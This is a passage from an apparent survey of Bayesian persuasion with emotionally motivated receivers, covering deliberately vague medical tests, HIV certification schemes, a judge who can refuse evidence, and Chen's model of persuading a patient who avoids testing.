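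Schweizer and Szech reply that the theorem's premise never holds for their patient. If b_t is above 0, the full test is neither the best nor the worst at any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Her demand does vary with her prior, since she wants no information if her prior is below b_t and a vague test if it is above. If the only options are the exact test and no test, the worked case even produces the familiar pattern. The exact test is worth p/2, which exceeds the value of no test if p is above 0.382, so she would take it if she thought her chance of being healthy was 40 percent and refuse it at 35 percent.

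This answers most of the objection, because clinics usually offer only those two options. It doesn't cover people who, when confident, prefer the exact test to every vaguer one. The patient in the worked case would choose a slightly vague test over the exact one even at a prior of 0.99. An experimenter could offer both tests to people with high priors to see which kind of person is more common. Existing evidence on how demand varies is mixed: some raffle participants fit the familiar pattern, but people at risk of Huntington's do not.

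In *Living with Risk*, Epstein (2008) answers the objection by giving up expected utility. In this model people distort probabilities, and the distortion may depend on whether the risk resolves soon or they must live with it. Suppose a 90 percent chance of good health counts as 85 percent if the answer is coming soon and as 80 percent if it is years away. A 10 percent chance counts as 5 percent if the answer is coming soon and as 8 percent if it is years away. Someone with these weights wants early news at 90 percent and would rather wait at 10 percent. Epstein acknowledges that the available evidence did not establish whether the two distortions differ in this way.

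The worked case is an expected-utility model, and the patient's choice between full information and none changes at a prior of 0.382. So Epstein also concedes too much in writing that the expected-utility version of the model can't produce attitudes that vary with the prior.

Neither reply accounts for every example. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a student choosing a thesis adviser. The student most prefers a lenient adviser who sometimes praises weak work, then an honest one, then a tough one who sometimes condemns good work. They prove that no utility function over beliefs can produce this ranking across a wide range of priors. A Bayesian student would hear praise more often from the lenient adviser but would believe it less. Epstein suspects that examples like this have other causes, such as cognitive dissonance. Eliaz and Spiegler conclude that the most reasonable remedy is to drop the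 assumption of Bayesian updating.

### Certificates that protect other people

When a disease is infectious, refusing a test can harm others. In *AIDS Policy and Psychology*, Caplin and Eliaz (2003) design a vague test whose main purpose is to stop HIV from spreading. In their model, three people can each be tested, and potential sexual partners can see a certificate of health. A match gives each partner a payoff of 1, and becoming infected lowers a person's payoff by H. If nobody feared the result, everyone would take an exact test, people would match only with others of the same status, and there would be no new infections. If people are afraid enough of learning for certain that they are infected, nobody takes the exact test and the virus spreads.

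The proposed solution is to certify only some of the healthy people and none of the infected. Suppose 10 in every 100 people are infected and H is 5. The scheme certifies 75 of the 90 healthy people. The other 25 people include the 10 who are infected, so an uncertified person has a 40 percent chance of being infected. Being uncertified is therefore less frightening than a definite diagnosis, and a certificate makes it easier to find a partner, so people agree to be tested.

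The bad result must still indicate enough risk to change behavior. An uncertified person has a 60 percent chance of being healthy, and so of having something to lose, while an uncertified partner has a 40 percent chance of being infected. The expected loss from a match is 0.6 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.2, which exceeds the benefit, so uncertified people stay apart. If the scheme certified only 60 people, an uncertified partner's chance of being infected would fall to 25 percent and the expected loss to 0.94. Leaving aside any added anxiety, uncertified people would then match with each other, and some would become infected. A doctor concerned only with a patient's comfort would have no reason to keep the risk indicated by a bad result above a minimum.

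The 15 healthy people without certificates miss out on safe matches. Caplin and Eliaz avoid this waste with a scheme that considers all three results together and always certifies two people with the same status, even if both are infected. A certificate shows that the pair can match safely, but not that they are healthy. Like pooled blood, the scheme fails if one person's status becomes known.

The model leaves out treatment. An infected person who is uncertified would have less reason to start antiretroviral drugs than one with a definite diagnosis, so where those drugs are available, the case for a vague HIV test is much weaker than the model implies.

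### Ethical objections

A deliberately vague test harms some healthy people whom an exact test would have cleared. In the worked case, 48 of the 500 healthy patients are left believing they are 91 percent likely to be ill, and they plan for an illness they don't have. Each suffers a planning loss of (1 − 0.088)² = 0.83, compared with 0.25 if she had never been tested. Even with this loss included, the test is worthwhile on average in the model, and each patient accepted the odds beforehand. Still, one of these patients may decide against having children because of a result that the laboratory could have made accurate.

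The test need not deceive anyone. In Schweizer and Szech's model, the patient knows the test's design before she agrees to it, and the doctor tells her the exact probability that follows from her result. Schweizer and Szech want vague tests to be available alongside exact ones, so that frightened patients have an alternative to going untested. That defense is weaker for the HIV certificates, which limit who gets good news partly for the benefit of others. Caplin and Eliaz acknowledge that ruling out such distortions as immoral or illegal would severely limit the available schemes, but they reply that such rules may themselves be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds.

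The scheme is also hard for the doctor to follow. Caplin and Eliaz show that a caring official who found everyone healthy would want to certify them all, so they suggest having a machine issue the certificates. They also suggest developing tests with a natural gray area, so that no one would have to withhold a result.

A right to one's own medical information also complicates the design. Independent Nurse quotes a European convention that entitles people to any information collected about their health, but also provides that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed." If a computer randomizes the report after an exact test, the laboratory may hold a definite result that the patient is entitled to see. If blood samples are pooled instead, a positive tube gives no individual result for the patient to request.

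Keeping a result from a patient is harder when her doctors must act on it. *The right not to know and preimplantation genetic diagnosis for Huntington's disease* (2009) deals with people who may carry the mutation and want children without it, but do not want to learn their own status. A clinic that selects embryos for them may discover that status, and must then avoid revealing it through the treatment it offers.

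## A sender with its own aims and a receiver who may refuse to listen

The doctor who designs a vague test wants what is best for the patient, but a company that sells a treatment wants sales.

### When feelings make no difference

Suppose the receiver has to observe the message, and her payoff is p(ν) + E_ν[u_c(a, ω)], the sum of her feeling about a belief and an ordinary payoff. Suppose also that the sender's payoff, v(a, ω), depends only on the receiver's action and the true state. Then any signal that is best for the sender when the receiver has no feelings about beliefs is also best here.

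To prove this, take any belief ν and any two actions a and b. The receiver prefers a if p(ν) + E_ν[u_c(a, ω)] is larger than p(ν) + E_ν[u_c(b, ω)]. The term p(ν) cancels, so she takes the same action at every belief as a receiver with no feelings, and has ties at the same beliefs. The sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's belief, v̂, is therefore also the same, as is its concave envelope, so the same signals are optimal. The proof puts no restriction on p, so the sender doesn't need to measure it. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) makes the more general point that the sender only needs to know which beliefs lead to which action.

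Suppose the judge in the courtroom example, who earns 1 for a correct verdict, also gets kν(1 − ν) from uncertainty, where ν is her belief in guilt. If she must listen, the prosecutor still moves her belief to 0 or 0.5 and still convicts 60 percent of defendants. Her payoff falls from 0.7 + 0.21k to 0.7 + 0.15k. The loss, 0.06k, is k times the variance of her posteriors.

The third condition fails if the prosecutor cares about the judge's peace of mind and gets wν(1 − ν) from it, on top of 1 for a conviction. The envelope of this payoff shows that he keeps the standard signal as long as w is at most 4. Above that, he tells her less, and "acquit" leaves her with some doubt, at a belief of 0.5 − 1/√w. With w = 6.25, her belief moves to 0.1 or 0.5 and she convicts half the defendants. Once w reaches 25, he tells her nothing.

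### When the feeling depends on the action

The cancellation fails if the receiver's feeling depends on what she does. Suppose the judge dislikes doubt only when she has convicted someone, so that convicting gives her ν − 1.5ν(1 − ν) and acquitting gives her 1 − ν. She now convicts only if her belief in guilt is at least 2/3, and the prosecutor's best conviction rate falls to 0.3/(2/3) = 45 percent. If she instead dislikes doubt only when she has acquitted someone, she convicts at any belief of 1/3 or more, and the rate rises to 90 percent. A prosecutor who knows that the judge dislikes doubt, but not which verdict makes it worse, can't tell whether to disclose more or less than usual.

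In both cases one message per verdict is still enough, because the beliefs at which she convicts form a single interval. Anunrojwong and colleagues study receivers for whom one message per action may not be enough. They call a receiver "risk-conscious" if her payoff from an action may be nonlinear in her belief. One of their applications is a customer who joins a queue only if her average wait plus a multiple of its standard deviation is low enough.

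Suppose the wait is either 10 or 50 minutes, with a 0.8 chance of 50, and she joins if the mean plus one standard deviation is at most 52 minutes. With no information, the mean is 42 and the standard deviation is 16, so she leaves. If the operator tells her the exact wait, she joins either way, because even 50 minutes for certain is within her limit. An operator who only wants her to join should therefore tell her the exact wait. He can't replace the two messages with a single "join" message, because her belief would stay at 0.8 and she would leave.

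Such complete success is impossible with a standard receiver who would otherwise decline, because any action she took after every message would also be her best action at the prior.

Anunrojwong and colleagues find the best signal by choosing how often each action should occur in each state. Let t_a(ω) be the joint probability that the state is ω and the receiver takes action a. The sender maximizes the sum of t_a(ω)v(a, ω) subject to two requirements:

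1. For each state, the probabilities t_a(ω) add up to the prior probability of that state.
2. For each action that she sometimes takes, the average belief at which she takes it is an average of beliefs at which she would choose it.

She doesn't have to be willing to choose the action at the average belief. The customer joins if her belief in a long wait is below about 0.55 or above about 0.997. Averages of these beliefs cover everything from 0 to 1, so the method confirms that the sender can get her to join every time at a prior of 0.8. The sender then splits each average into actual beliefs and sends one message for each. The sender never needs more messages per action than there are states.

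It can come close to that limit. In one of their examples, there are four equally likely states, and the receiver acts only if she is at least two-thirds sure of one particular state among the first three. The first three states could be possible destinations of a surprise trip, and the fourth its cancellation. The organizer names the true destination, or one of the three at random if the trip will be canceled. The traveler is then 75 percent sure of the destination she hears, so she always books. With only two messages, she would book at most three times in eight.

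This traveler may have ordinary feelings and just need to pack, which is pointless unless she knows where she is going. Anunrojwong and colleagues point out that later decisions like packing make even a standard decision maker's payoff nonlinear in her beliefs, so the method is useful to a sender who can't tell which explanation is right.

The computation may still be hard if the sets of beliefs have complicated shapes. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, solves it for a receiver who judges each action by its average payoff in the worst share r of cases, for example the worst tenth. Merging two messages that recommend the same action can change which outcomes make up that worst tenth, so the receiver may no longer choose that action. Chen therefore labels each message with both the recommended action and the formula that gives the action's worst-case average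 at the belief the message produces. Each action has at most one formula per state, so with three actions and ten states the sender needs at most 30 messages and can find the best signal with a linear program of 300 variables.

### When the judge can refuse

Patients, customers and clients can often refuse information that upsets them, though real judges can't turn down evidence for that reason. Suppose the judge in the model can refuse. She learns how the prosecutor has designed the investigation, then chooses to hear either the whole result or none of it, and accepts if she is indifferent. The prosecutor now faces a participation constraint, because the signal must give the judge an average payoff of at least 0.7 + 0.21k, which is what she gets by refusing.

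The standard signal, which has no instrumental value to her, violates it for any k above 0.

To find what she will accept, first note that the prosecutor needs only one message per verdict, because merging messages that lead to the same verdict keeps the conviction rate and tells her less, which she likes. Let x be her belief after "acquit" and y her belief after "convict". The conviction rate is q = (0.3 − x)/(y − x). Compared with acquitting, each conviction at belief y raises her chance of a correct verdict by 2y − 1. She accepts if this gain covers her dislike of learning:

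q(2y − 1) ≥ k(0.3 − x)(y − 0.3).

The product on the right, apart from k, is the variance of her posteriors. The prosecutor chooses x and y to maximize q.

| k | Belief after "acquit" | Belief after "convict" | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| 10/7 | 0 | 0.7 | 43% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 20% | 78% |
| 2.5 or more | – | – | 0% | 70% |

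At the best signal the constraint holds with equality. Dividing both sides by 0.3 − x gives 2y − 1 = k(y − x)(y − 0.3). Solving this for y − x and substituting it into q gives

q = 1 − k(y − 0.3)²/(2y − 1).

The fraction (y − 0.3)²/(2y − 1) is smallest at y = 0.7, where it equals 0.4. So the best conviction rate is 1 − 0.4k, with x = 0.7 − 1/k. Because x cannot be negative, this solution requires k to be at least 10/7. For smaller k, the prosecutor sets x = 0, and y is the smaller root of ky² − (2 + 0.3k)y + 1 = 0. With k = 1, that root is 0.582, and q = 0.3/0.582 = 51.5 percent.

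Disclosure therefore rises with her aversion at first and then falls. When k is small, the prosecutor wins her consent by removing innocent people from the "convict" group, which makes the investigation more useful to her. Above k = 10/7, more accuracy would upset her more than it helped, so he starts putting guilty people in the "acquit" group to leave some doubt there. With k = 2 and 1,000 defendants, she convicts 200, of whom 60 are innocent, and acquits 800, of whom 160 are guilty.

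The judge ranks signals as the guesser who enjoyed uncertainty did, so a benevolent clerk would choose the same posteriors for her. At k = 2 these are 0.25 and 0.75, so even the clerk would leave her in doubt, and she would convict only 10 percent of the time. At k = 2.5 the lower posterior reaches her prior of 0.3, and the clerk would tell her nothing. The prosecutor's influence also ends there, because if no signal could make the receiver better off than silence, she would accept a self-interested sender's signal only if it left her indifferent.

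The judge gains nothing overall from the prosecutor's signal at any k, since the extra correct verdicts exactly offset her discomfort. But at k = 1, the right to refuse saves her the 0.06 she would lose if she had to hear the standard signal, and it reduces the share of defendants she wrongly convicts from 30 to 21.5 percent. A lone receiver can never lose from having this right. If she would accept the signal the sender would otherwise have imposed, he has no reason to change it. If she would refuse it, she gets at least her payoff from refusing, which is higher than her payoff from that signal.

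A sender can also meet the constraint by persuading people that they can use the information. Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*, let participants in India receive or avoid an estimate of how much air pollution shortens lives in their district, and later asked them to recall it. Making participants feel more able to act significantly improved their recall, especially among those who had started out optimistic. The experiment found the same pattern in the United States. Recall is only indirect evidence about willingness to listen, since people can forget unwelcome news they agreed to hear.

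### The envelope with a constraint

In larger problems, the sender can add the constraint to his payoff with a multiplier λ and draw the concave envelope of v̂(ν) + λU(ν), where U is the receiver's maximized utility. For the judge with k = 2, the multiplier is 10. If she received an extra 0.001 of utility for listening, the conviction rate would rise by about one percentage point.

The price depends on the prior, as *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes in its summary of later work by Doval and Skreta. In the standard courtroom example, the prosecutor aims for the same two posteriors at every prior below 0.5. With k = 2, his targets change with the prior. They are 0.2 and 0.7 at a prior of 0.3, and 0.1 and 0.6 at a prior of 0.4, where the price is only 3.3.

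The constraint can also increase the number of messages the sender needs. A standard sender never needs more posteriors than there are states. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) shows that one constraint may require one more, and *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) extends this to N + K posteriors for N states and K constraints. The sender facing the averse judge needed only two messages because merging messages made the judge more willing to listen, but a sender facing a receiver who likes information may need a third.

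### Curiosity as payment for attention

Suppose now that listening takes time and effort, which lowers the judge's payoff by c. She is also curious, so a signal raises her payoff by γ times the variance of its posteriors, in addition to its usefulness. The standard signal's posteriors have a variance of 0.06, so she listens to it if 0.06γ is at least c.

If she is less curious than that, the prosecutor has to add something useful. His cheapest addition is to prove guilt beyond doubt in a share t of all cases. Her beliefs are then 0, 0.5 and 1, and she convicts after both of the last two. Each proven case raises her chance of a correct verdict by 1 but uses up guilty defendants whom he could have mixed with innocent ones, so the conviction rate is 0.6 − t. The variance is 0.06 + 0.5t, which gives

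t = (c − 0.06γ)/(1 + 0.5γ).

| Curiosity γ, with c = 0.05 | Cases with certain proof of guilt | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 58.4% | 71.6% |
| 0.83 or more | 0% | 60% | 70% |

The prosecutor can keep a curious judge's attention while telling her less than he would have to tell an incurious one, so her verdicts are less accurate. He uses three messages for two verdicts because merging the two that lead to conviction would make the signal less interesting.

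The raffle experiments suggest that information itself can reward people for listening. Since participants valued a weak clue more than full revelation, a sender may be able to hold people's attention with even less information than the formula implies.

### Attention that costs effort

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies a receiver who chooses how much effort to make, which determines her chance of seeing the message. She privately knows her cost of effort and how good her alternative to the sender's preferred action is. Under a common assumption about how these alternatives vary, some optimal signal reveals the exact state if it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. For instance, a firm might publish precise scores for its weaker products and describe all the others as "good".

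Dall'Ara proves that when effort has a small cost, the cutoff is higher than when it has none, so the sender reveals more. As in the courtroom, a signal designed for a receiver who has to listen can leave her with no benefit from listening, so the sender has to give her some. The proof covers only small costs that the sender knows. In the same model, the sender gains nothing by offering a menu of signals for different types of receiver, because a single signal can produce the same choices.

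The sender may also want attention for its own sake. Dall'Ara considers a dictator who owns the media and collects advertising revenue. His best policy may be to divide the high states into two groups and send a different message for each, to both attract an audience and influence it.

In this model, paying attention takes the same effort whatever the receiver learns. If her effort were instead proportional to the variance of her posteriors, she would rank signals exactly as the judge who enjoys uncertainty does, with k as the effort per unit of variance. But she could also choose to take in only part of a signal. Offered posteriors of 0.2 and 0.7 at k = 2, the judge would prefer to learn less from the "acquit" message and end at 0.25 or 0.7, which would halve the conviction rate.

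The prosecutor does best with a signal that the receiver would choose to hear in full. For k between about 0.82 and 2.5, this signal's posteriors are 0.7 and 0.7 − √(0.4/k), and the conviction rate is 1 − √(0.4k). The rate is 37 percent at k = 1 and 11 percent at k = 2, compared with 51.5 and 20 percent when the receiver had to hear the whole signal or none of it, so being able to listen selectively gives a receiver more power than being able to refuse.

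The receiver may also be able to get information elsewhere. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), she can buy more after hearing from the sender. The sender can always supply whatever she would have bought, so there is an optimal signal after which she buys nothing. Suppose a judge who doesn't care about information for its own sake can investigate further at a cost of 5 times the variance of her resulting beliefs. She would investigate at any belief in guilt between 0.4 and 0.6, so the prosecutor has to raise her belief to 0.6, and he wins a conviction 50 percent of the time. If the cost falls to 2.5 times the variance, he has to raise it to 0.7 and wins 43 percent of the time.

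With two states and two actions, access to other sources helps the receiver. Matysková and Montes show that it can hurt her when there are more actions. In their example, the receiver reacts more strongly to news than the sender would like. As her own research becomes easier, he tells her less so that she doesn't learn enough to take an extreme action. She ends up doing no research and knowing less than she did when research was harder.

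Competition between senders can have the opposite effect. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that if attention is costly enough, there is an equilibrium in which two competing sellers both disclose everything. In one version, with an attention cost of 1, this holds for any prior between 1/4 and 3/4. There may be other equilibria in which they disclose less.

### Refusing where others can see

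A receiver with no feelings about her beliefs may still refuse useful information if other people will react to her refusal. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give the example of a government agency buying internet service. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and can publish a report that shows which. A small company can invest in one of the solutions or in neither before bidding. A large company only decides whether to bid high or low.

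If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right solution, the large one responds by bidding low, and the small company earns 1. The agency also gets 1, the most it can. But suppose the small company submits its bid before the report comes out, so that its rival knows it hasn't read it. Investing without the report would be a mistake, so the small company doesn't invest. The large company no longer faces a well-prepared competitor and bids high. The small company earns 2 and the agency gets 0.

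This works only if the refusal is public and irreversible. If the small company could read the report in secret, it would, and its rival would expect it to. The judge's reason for refusing doesn't depend on anyone else knowing about it. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Taneva and Wiseman list other reasons why a lone receiver might turn down free information, including self-control problems and a taste for suspense.

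A designer who anticipates public refusal can make the information more rewarding, as the prosecutor does, or make ignorance worse for whoever chooses it. The second approach can require giving one player information whose only purpose is to help punish another for not looking. Letting the players talk can also help. Suppose player 2 would punish player 1 only if player 2 is uninformed, but needs information to do what the designer wants. The designer can give player 1 the information meant for player 2 and have player 1 pass it on. If player 1 refuses to look, player 2 stays uninformed and punishes player 1.

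Unlike a lone receiver, players in a game can be worse off for having the right to refuse information. Taneva and Wiseman show that this can happen to all of them at once, even when the designer wants only to maximize their payoffs. One player's refusal changes what the others do, and what the designer does to prevent refusals can lower everyone's payoff.

### When the sender misjudges the receiver

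If the judge can refuse to listen, a prosecutor who wrongly thinks she has no feelings about information offers the standard signal and gets no convictions, even if k is only 0.01. Had he known, he could have won convictions in 59.9 percent of cases. He loses few convictions by designing for a k slightly higher than he expects, and this protects him because a signal that one judge accepts is acceptable to every less averse judge.

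When the sender is more uncertain about k, being cautious loses him more convictions. Suppose k is either 1 or 2. The signal designed for k = 1 gives 51.5 percent convictions if k is 1 and none if k is 2. The cautious signal, designed for k = 2, gives 20 percent in both cases. If he can assign probabilities to the two values, he should choose the cautious signal only if the chance that k = 2 is above 61 percent.

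If he can't, the choice depends on how he deals with not knowing the receiver's utility. If he considers only the worst case, he designs for k = 2. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) studies a sender who instead minimizes his largest possible regret, meaning how far he falls short of what he could have achieved had he known the receiver's utility. His largest regret is 31.5 points if he designs for k = 2 and only 20 if he designs for k = 1, so by this criterion he designs for k = 1.

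Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, ask how much harm very small errors can do when the receiver must listen and has standard preferences. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or not. She gets 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one and 0 from rejection. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate and breaks the tie in her favor, she can reveal everything and expect 0.5. If he prefers the short-term contract by any amount, he never offers the long-term one and she expects less than 0.1.

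Such cases are rare. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that for almost all payoffs, the sender loses little from a small mistake about the receiver's preferences, whether he plans for the worst case or minimizes regret. In the standard courtroom, for example, raising the judge's belief after "convict" from 0.5 to 0.51 makes her strictly prefer to convict and lowers the conviction rate only to 58.8 percent. The theorem doesn't cover a receiver who can refuse to listen. In the reworked courtroom, the best achievable conviction rate also changes smoothly with k, but the prosecutor has to change the signal to reach it.

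Larger errors can matter even if she has to listen. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) considers a receiver who sometimes chooses the worse action, but does so less often when the difference in payoffs is larger. Suppose the judge behaves this way and convicts 88 percent of the time when her belief in guilt is 0.6. At 0.5 she convicts half the time, so the standard signal gets the prosecutor convictions in only 30 percent of cases. Raising her belief to 0.62 gets him 44 percent. The paper finds that in its setting, censorship remains the best type of signal under three criteria for handling the sender's uncertainty about how rational the receiver is, although the cutoff may differ between them.

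*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out that a biased receiver may gain or lose when the sender wrongly assumes that she follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the judge moves only 90 percent of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. The standard signal raises her belief to only 0.48, so she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. A prosecutor who knew about her bias would give her stronger evidence, and she would be right 72.6 percent of the time. If she instead moved 10 percent too far, a prosecutor who knew this would exploit it by giving her weaker evidence, which would lower her accuracy to 67.7 percent, so she would be better off if he thought she was Bayesian.

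## Persuading a patient who avoids testing

A patient who may be ill must decide whether to take a test and, if it shows that he is sick, whether to accept treatment, whereas the judge in the courtroom made only one decision. Reassurance makes the test easier to face, but a reassured patient may then refuse treatment. In *Information Greenhouse*, Zhuo Chen (2024) works out what a doctor should tell the patient if her only aim is to maximize his chance of ending up healthy.

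### The test and the treatment

The patient is well with probability α. A free, fully accurate test would show whether he is well, and he must take it before he can be treated. Treatment raises a sick patient's chance of survival but lowers his payoff by c, through expense, pain or both, where survival is worth 1. He doesn't know how dangerous the disease is if untreated. The doctor controls only the information about this prognosis. She can release some before he decides about the test and more afterwards, and she commits to her whole plan at the start.

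For example, let α be 1/2. A sick patient survives with probability 0.95 if treated. If untreated, he survives with probability 0.9 if the prognosis is good and 0 if it is bad. Treatment lowers his payoff by 0.8, so his expected payoff from it is 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. If he believes the prognosis is good with probability μ, his expected payoff without treatment is 0.9μ. Once he knows he is sick, he therefore accepts treatment only if 0.9μ ≤ 0.15, or μ ≤ 1/6.

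His feelings matter earlier, when he decides about the test. Chen uses Caplin and Leahy's psychological expected utility with a concave φ, so a patient who expects a payoff of v feels φ(v) while he waits. With φ(v) = √v, his payoffs at belief μ are

test, then treatment if sick: ½ + ½√0.15 = 0.694

test, but no treatment: ½ + ½√(0.9μ)

no test: √(½ + 0.45μ)

If he were certain of the bad prognosis, the test would give him 0.694 and refusing it would give him √½ = 0.707, so he would refuse, even though the disease would certainly kill him if he had it. Chen calls such a patient fear-avoidant, and one who would take the test in that position fear-reactive. This patient would be fear-reactive if the treatment cost 0.778 or less.

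### Disclosure as a threat

Suppose the patient initially believes the prognosis is good with probability 0.8. If he refuses the test and hears nothing more, his payoff is √0.86 = 0.927. If he takes it, his expected payoff is at most 0.924, whatever the doctor promises to say afterward. The same problem arises with every fear-avoidant patient. At each belief, testing gives him less than refusing, and because his payoff from refusing is concave, no mixture of beliefs after the test can raise his expected payoff enough to change that. The doctor therefore has to make refusing less attractive.

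A standard sender would do this by threatening to withhold information. In Ball's *Dynamic Information Provision* (2023), a sender who reports on a changing situation asks the receiver to tilt his actions in the sender's favor, and stops all future reports if he disobeys. The receiver complies as long as he loses no more by tilting his actions than he would by acting without reports later. In Ely and Szydlowski's *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), an employer also uses information to keep someone working. She first makes him optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, she tells him only once he has done enough to want to finish.

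Silence is no threat to a patient who would rather not know. Chen's doctor instead threatens to tell him the exact prognosis if he refuses the test. He would then have a 0.8 chance of learning that it is good and a 0.2 chance of learning that it is bad, so his payoff from refusing would be

0.8 × √0.95 + 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.921.

The patient's payoff from refusing is concave in his belief, so full disclosure is the harshest threat available. The threat lowers the value of refusing by only 0.006, but that is enough to bring it below 0.924. It would have no effect on a standard patient, whose payoff from refusing is linear in his belief.

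### What to say after a bad result

The doctor must decide what to say if the test shows that the patient is sick. The table compares four plans for a patient with a belief of 0.8 who would get 0.921 by refusing.

| Plan after a bad result | Possible beliefs in the good prognosis | Value of taking the test | Does he take it? | Treatments per 1,000 sick patients, if they took the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
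| Say nothing | 0.8 | 0.924 | Yes | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 or 0.91 | 0.921 | Yes, just | 122 |
| Reveal everything | 0 or 1 | 0.918 | No | 200 |
| Warn | 1/6 or 1 | 0.907 | No | 240 |

The more treatments a plan would produce, the less willing the patient is to take the test. The doctor most prefers the warning, a signal whose good news is exact, meaning that only patients with a good prognosis hear it. Its bad news is vague, since it goes to all 200 patients with a bad prognosis and to 40 of the 800 with a good one. Patients who hear the bad news therefore believe they have a 1/6 chance of a good prognosis, which is just low enough for them to accept treatment. The comforting signal has exact bad news and vague good news.

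Schweizer and Szech's doctor comforts her patient with a test whose good result is exact, whereas Chen's doctor makes the bad result exact. The difference comes from the treatment. Once Chen's patient is pessimistic enough to accept it, further bad news about his chances of surviving untreated doesn't hurt him. The doctor can therefore make the bad news exact without hurting him more, and doing so lets the doctor deliver bad news less often.

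To find the best comforting signal, let x be his belief after the good news. He reaches it with probability 0.8/x, so he is just willing to take the test if

(1 − 0.8/x) × 0.694 + (0.8/x) × [½ + ½√(0.9x)] = 0.921.

The only solution above 0.8 is about 0.91. The doctor wants x to be as high as possible, because the share of sick patients who accept treatment is 1 − 0.8/x. Chen proves a general version of this "best-good-news" rule. When the patient would reject the doctor's favorite signal, she should choose the signal with the most convincing good news among those that still get him to take the test. If full disclosure would have been enough to get him to take it, she can keep the good news fully accurate and make the warning more accurate. Otherwise she has to make the good news less accurate.

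Of the 200 patients with the bad prognosis, 122 hear the truth and accept treatment. The other 78 hear the same comforting message as the 800 with the good prognosis, refuse treatment and die. Treatment would have saved about 74 of them. In total, 836 of the 1,000 survive, compared with 720 if nobody took the test, which is what would happen if the doctor insisted on telling the whole truth.

Most of the 878 refusals make sense for the patient. Someone with the good prognosis would give up 0.8 to raise his chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.95. Chen's doctor counts only survival, so she would like him to accept. If everyone had to take the test, her warning would frighten 40 of every 1,000 sick patients into treatment and save two more lives than full disclosure would. Those 40 would give up far more than the treatment is worth to them. A doctor who also counted what patients give up would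 have no reason to exaggerate the danger.

Comfort is useful only because the patient dislikes information. Chen checks this by replacing the patient's fear with an ordinary cost of taking the test, such as a fee. More information then always makes the test more attractive to him, so the doctor persuades him to take it by telling him more. In her best signal after the test, good news is always exact.

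### Speaking before the test

A fear-avoidant patient will not take the test if he is too pessimistic or too optimistic. In the worked example, a promise of comfort can persuade him only if his belief is between about 0.59 and 0.99. Below that range, the threat has little effect because he already expects the worst. Above it, he is so confident that neither the threat nor the promise changes much.

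The doctor can bring some patients into the range by what she says before the test. If the prior is between about 0.62 and 0.83, she does best to say nothing until after the test. If the prior is 0.95, she tells most patients that the prognosis is good, and they skip the test. She lowers the other patients' belief to 0.83, and they take it. If the prior is 0.3, she raises the belief of 48 percent of patients to 0.62, but Bayes plausibility requires her to leave the other 52 percent certain of the bad prognosis. They refuse the test because they are fear-avoidant. With that prior, about 90 of every 1,000 sick patients accept treatment, although 700 have the bad prognosis.

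The 2024 version of the paper reported that good news is less convincing to patients who start out more optimistic. The September 2026 version corrects this, finding that good news is more convincing to fear-avoidant patients who start out more optimistic. In the worked case, good news raises the patient's belief from 0.6 to 0.72, or from 0.9 to 0.96.

For a fear-reactive patient, the doctor should warn in advance and say nothing more after the test. Suppose treatment costs 0.6, so that a sick patient accepts it at any belief up to 0.39. Taking the test and then the treatment gives him a payoff of ½ + ½√0.35 = 0.796. Under the threat of full disclosure, he prefers this to refusing if his belief is at most 0.33. From a prior of 0.8, the doctor's best signal gives a warning with probability 0.3, which moves his belief to 0.33, and otherwise gives good news, which moves it to 1. He takes the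 test only if he hears the warning, and then accepts treatment if he is sick.

This leads 299 of every 1,000 sick patients to accept treatment, including everyone with the bad prognosis. Chen proves that a fear-reactive patient never needs comfort after the test, because the doctor can give him any useful news before it instead. The timing matters little in this example, because the best plan that waits until after the test gets 298 patients to accept treatment. The threat isn't essential either. Without it, the doctor would have to lower the belief of those she warns to 0.30, and 284 would accept treatment. But no fear-avoidant patient would take the test without the threat.

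### When he can refuse the consultation

These plans assume that the patient can't avoid hearing what the doctor says. The advance warning leaves him with an expected payoff of 0.921, less than the 0.927 he would have had by staying at home. If he can refuse the whole consultation, the doctor faces a participation constraint like the one in the courtroom. Her threat no longer helps, because he won't hear the prognosis if he never visits her.

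The table shows the best plan at three treatment costs, starting from a belief of 0.8. The treatments are again per 1,000 sick patients.

| Cost of treatment | Plan if he has to listen | Treatments | Plan if he can stay away | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Warn before the test (0.33 or 1) | 299 | Warn more accurately (0.24 or 1) | 265 |
| 0.73 | Warn before the test (0.10 or 1) | 223 | Comfort before the test (0 or 0.85) | 59 |
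| 0.8 | Comfort after the test (0 or 0.91) | 122 | None works | 0 |

At a cost of 0.6, the doctor warns fewer patients who have the good prognosis, which makes her warning worth hearing. At a cost of 0.73, even complete accuracy would not bring the patient in, because he values full disclosure before the test at 0.9266 and staying away at 0.9274. The doctor therefore promises to give bad news less often than it is true. Patients who hear the bad news take the test and accept treatment, and those who hear the comforting message skip the test. Chen calls this precautionary comfort.

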